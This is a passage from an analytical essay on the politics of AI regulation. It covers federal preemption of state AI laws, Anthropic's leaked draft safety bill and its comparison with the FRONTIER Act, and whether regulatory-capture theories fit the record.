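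The two sides soon opposed each other in a Manhattan congressional primary. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target, and a group connected with Public First Action spent money to help him. OpenAI's president was therefore funding a campaign against a sponsor of a law that OpenAI had publicly supported.

Investors who oppose frontier rules are also trying to shape regulation to suit themselves. A venture capital firm whose start-ups would face fewer state laws has as direct an interest in preemption as Anthropic has in audits. This doesn't make the investors wrong, but anyone who discounts Anthropic's proposals because of self-interest has to discount the investors' proposals as well.

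### The fight over state law

AI companies have disagreed over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times because Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state ones.

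Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by linking it to broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators were less united than the count suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the ban, had found that voters opposed it by about three to one.

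Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill later that year and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

The House draft of June 2026 offered audits and safety reports from the largest developers in return for a three-year block on state rules. The Washington Examiner reported several objections. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits could expose trade secrets. The leaders of two trade unions called the draft a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Public Citizen's J.B. Branch doubted the audits would mean much without federal staff to enforce them.

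The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the preemption to frontier safety. Anthropic was meanwhile turning its own framework into a bill.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published the draft on 16 October. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) cites three people with knowledge of the effort, who said Anthropic's representatives had been promoting the draft on Capitol Hill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the text and said it represented the June framework.

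Several parts of it were much weaker than the framework had led people to expect. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers? | Firms that the Commerce Department has licensed | Firms that register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model? | The commerce secretary, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
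| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| What happens to the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws? | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the draft bill, an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would owe no deference to either. The judge would also have to consider the harm that stopping the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not stopping it. The judge would hear about that harm anyway in the department's case, but the one-sided instruction would still favour the developer.

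Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Because developers could pay their evaluators directly, the draft would have recreated most of the problems with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

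Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes a company on the defensive after long being seen as the safety-minded lab. Within four days it had promised changes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough". He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some of Anthropic's newer ideas. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, and argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that offers lawmakers a text is telling them what it would settle for.

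On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that he had not read the draft, that his staff had gone beyond their task by writing a complete document, and that its preemption language was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would lobby personally in the coming months.

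Overenthusiastic drafting could plausibly explain a preemption clause that is too wide, but not why evaluators could certify themselves or why officials could never set standards for them. It is also odd that the chief executive hadn't read the bill that would carry out his main policy, a month after he said publicly that AI needed to slow down.

Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration. That seems likely, since officials had used export controls against its models in June without an evaluator's finding or a hearing. A company with that experience would want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. But the draft would have protected every covered developer, including reckless ones, in the same way.

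### How the predictions compare with the record

| Prediction | Record | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers seek barriers to entry (Stigler) | OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023; Hassabis wants a compulsory pass later; Anthropic and OpenAI now want exemptions for small developers | Partial |
| They try to restrict substitutes (Stigler) | Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on AI chips | Good, but with another explanation |
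| The industry is mostly on one side (Stigler) | Developers and investors fund opposing campaigns | Poor |
| Sincere allies supply the moral case while the details favour companies (Yandle) | The October draft favoured developers, but safety groups attacked it within days | Half right |
| Companies cause policy to move away from the public interest (Carpenter and Moss) | State bills lost enforcement powers and outside evaluation before they passed or reached the governor | Plausible, not proved |

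The chip controls match Stigler's list most closely, and Sacks largely ignores them in his critique. Tighter controls would leave fewer good chips for the Chinese laboratories whose open-weight models compete with Anthropic's on price. Amodei has made a serious security case for the controls for years, but they would help his company's sales more directly than an audit requirement would.

Yandle's theory fits events up to the leak. Anthropic and the safety groups agreed on the aim, and the company's interests appeared in the clauses on evaluators, courts and state law. But unlike Yandle's Baptists, groups such as Encode read their ally's draft, and they objected loudly enough that Anthropic promised a revision. Anthropic's leaders, unlike the bootleggers, also say they share their allies' concerns, so staff can argue about the details inside the company.

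By Carpenter and Moss's standard, nobody has shown that the companies captured federal policy on frontier models, because Congress hasn't passed a law for them to capture. There is better evidence from the states. When Wiener amended S.B. 1047, he publicly connected the changes with Anthropic's concerns, which is close to proof that the company's request had an effect. Newsom then vetoed the bill, so the weaker text never took effect. S.B. 53 and RAISE lost their requirements for outside evaluation, but so many companies and trade groups lobbied on them that it is hard to blame any one of them for the loss.

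Whether the changes harmed the public is also uncertain. Removing early enforcement from S.B. 1047 may have been sensible if Amodei was right that nobody in 2024 knew enough to write good detailed rules, but if he was wrong, Californians lost about two years of protection.

The evidence for Sacks's charge that the companies want rules to keep small competitors out is therefore weak. Anthropic has repeatedly argued for the exemptions, which would cover most of those competitors. The evidence is stronger for the opposite charge, that the companies praise strong regulation and then weaken the text, above all because of the October draft. Amodei's November outline moved back towards stronger rules but, unlike the October draft, it is not a bill.

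### Motive and merit

None of this shows whether a proposal is good. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. The treaty that followed probably made DuPont money, but it also let the ozone layer begin to recover, so a government that rejected the limits because DuPont liked them would have made a serious mistake.

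Motives still matter when the public can't check a company's claims. If Anthropic says a model is dangerous and nobody else has tested it, people have to decide how far to trust Anthropic. Some of the evidence suggests sincerity. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and a six-week training delay is a lot for a company to accept just to create an impression. Karpf replies that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Both points are consistent with Amodei being frightened of the technology and also wanting his company to win.

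A sincerely proposed rule can also entrench the leading company. Suppose a limit made every developer advance at the same speed, and the leader was three months ahead when it took effect. The leader would still be three months ahead years later, even if its chief executive had proposed the limit purely out of fear. It would also have time to sign long contracts with the best customers. Congress could reduce this advantage by applying the limit only to the most capable models and letting everyone else catch up, but each new company at the frontier would then make the limit harder to enforce.

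A law requiring embedded evaluators could also entrench Anthropic, which already has a working arrangement with METR. If the law copied that arrangement, complying would cost Anthropic almost nothing, while its rivals would have to find evaluators, offices and lawyers. A law that required access for evaluators but let each company decide how to provide it would keep most of the safety benefit. A public body could also assign the evaluators, which would answer part of Sacks's complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic.
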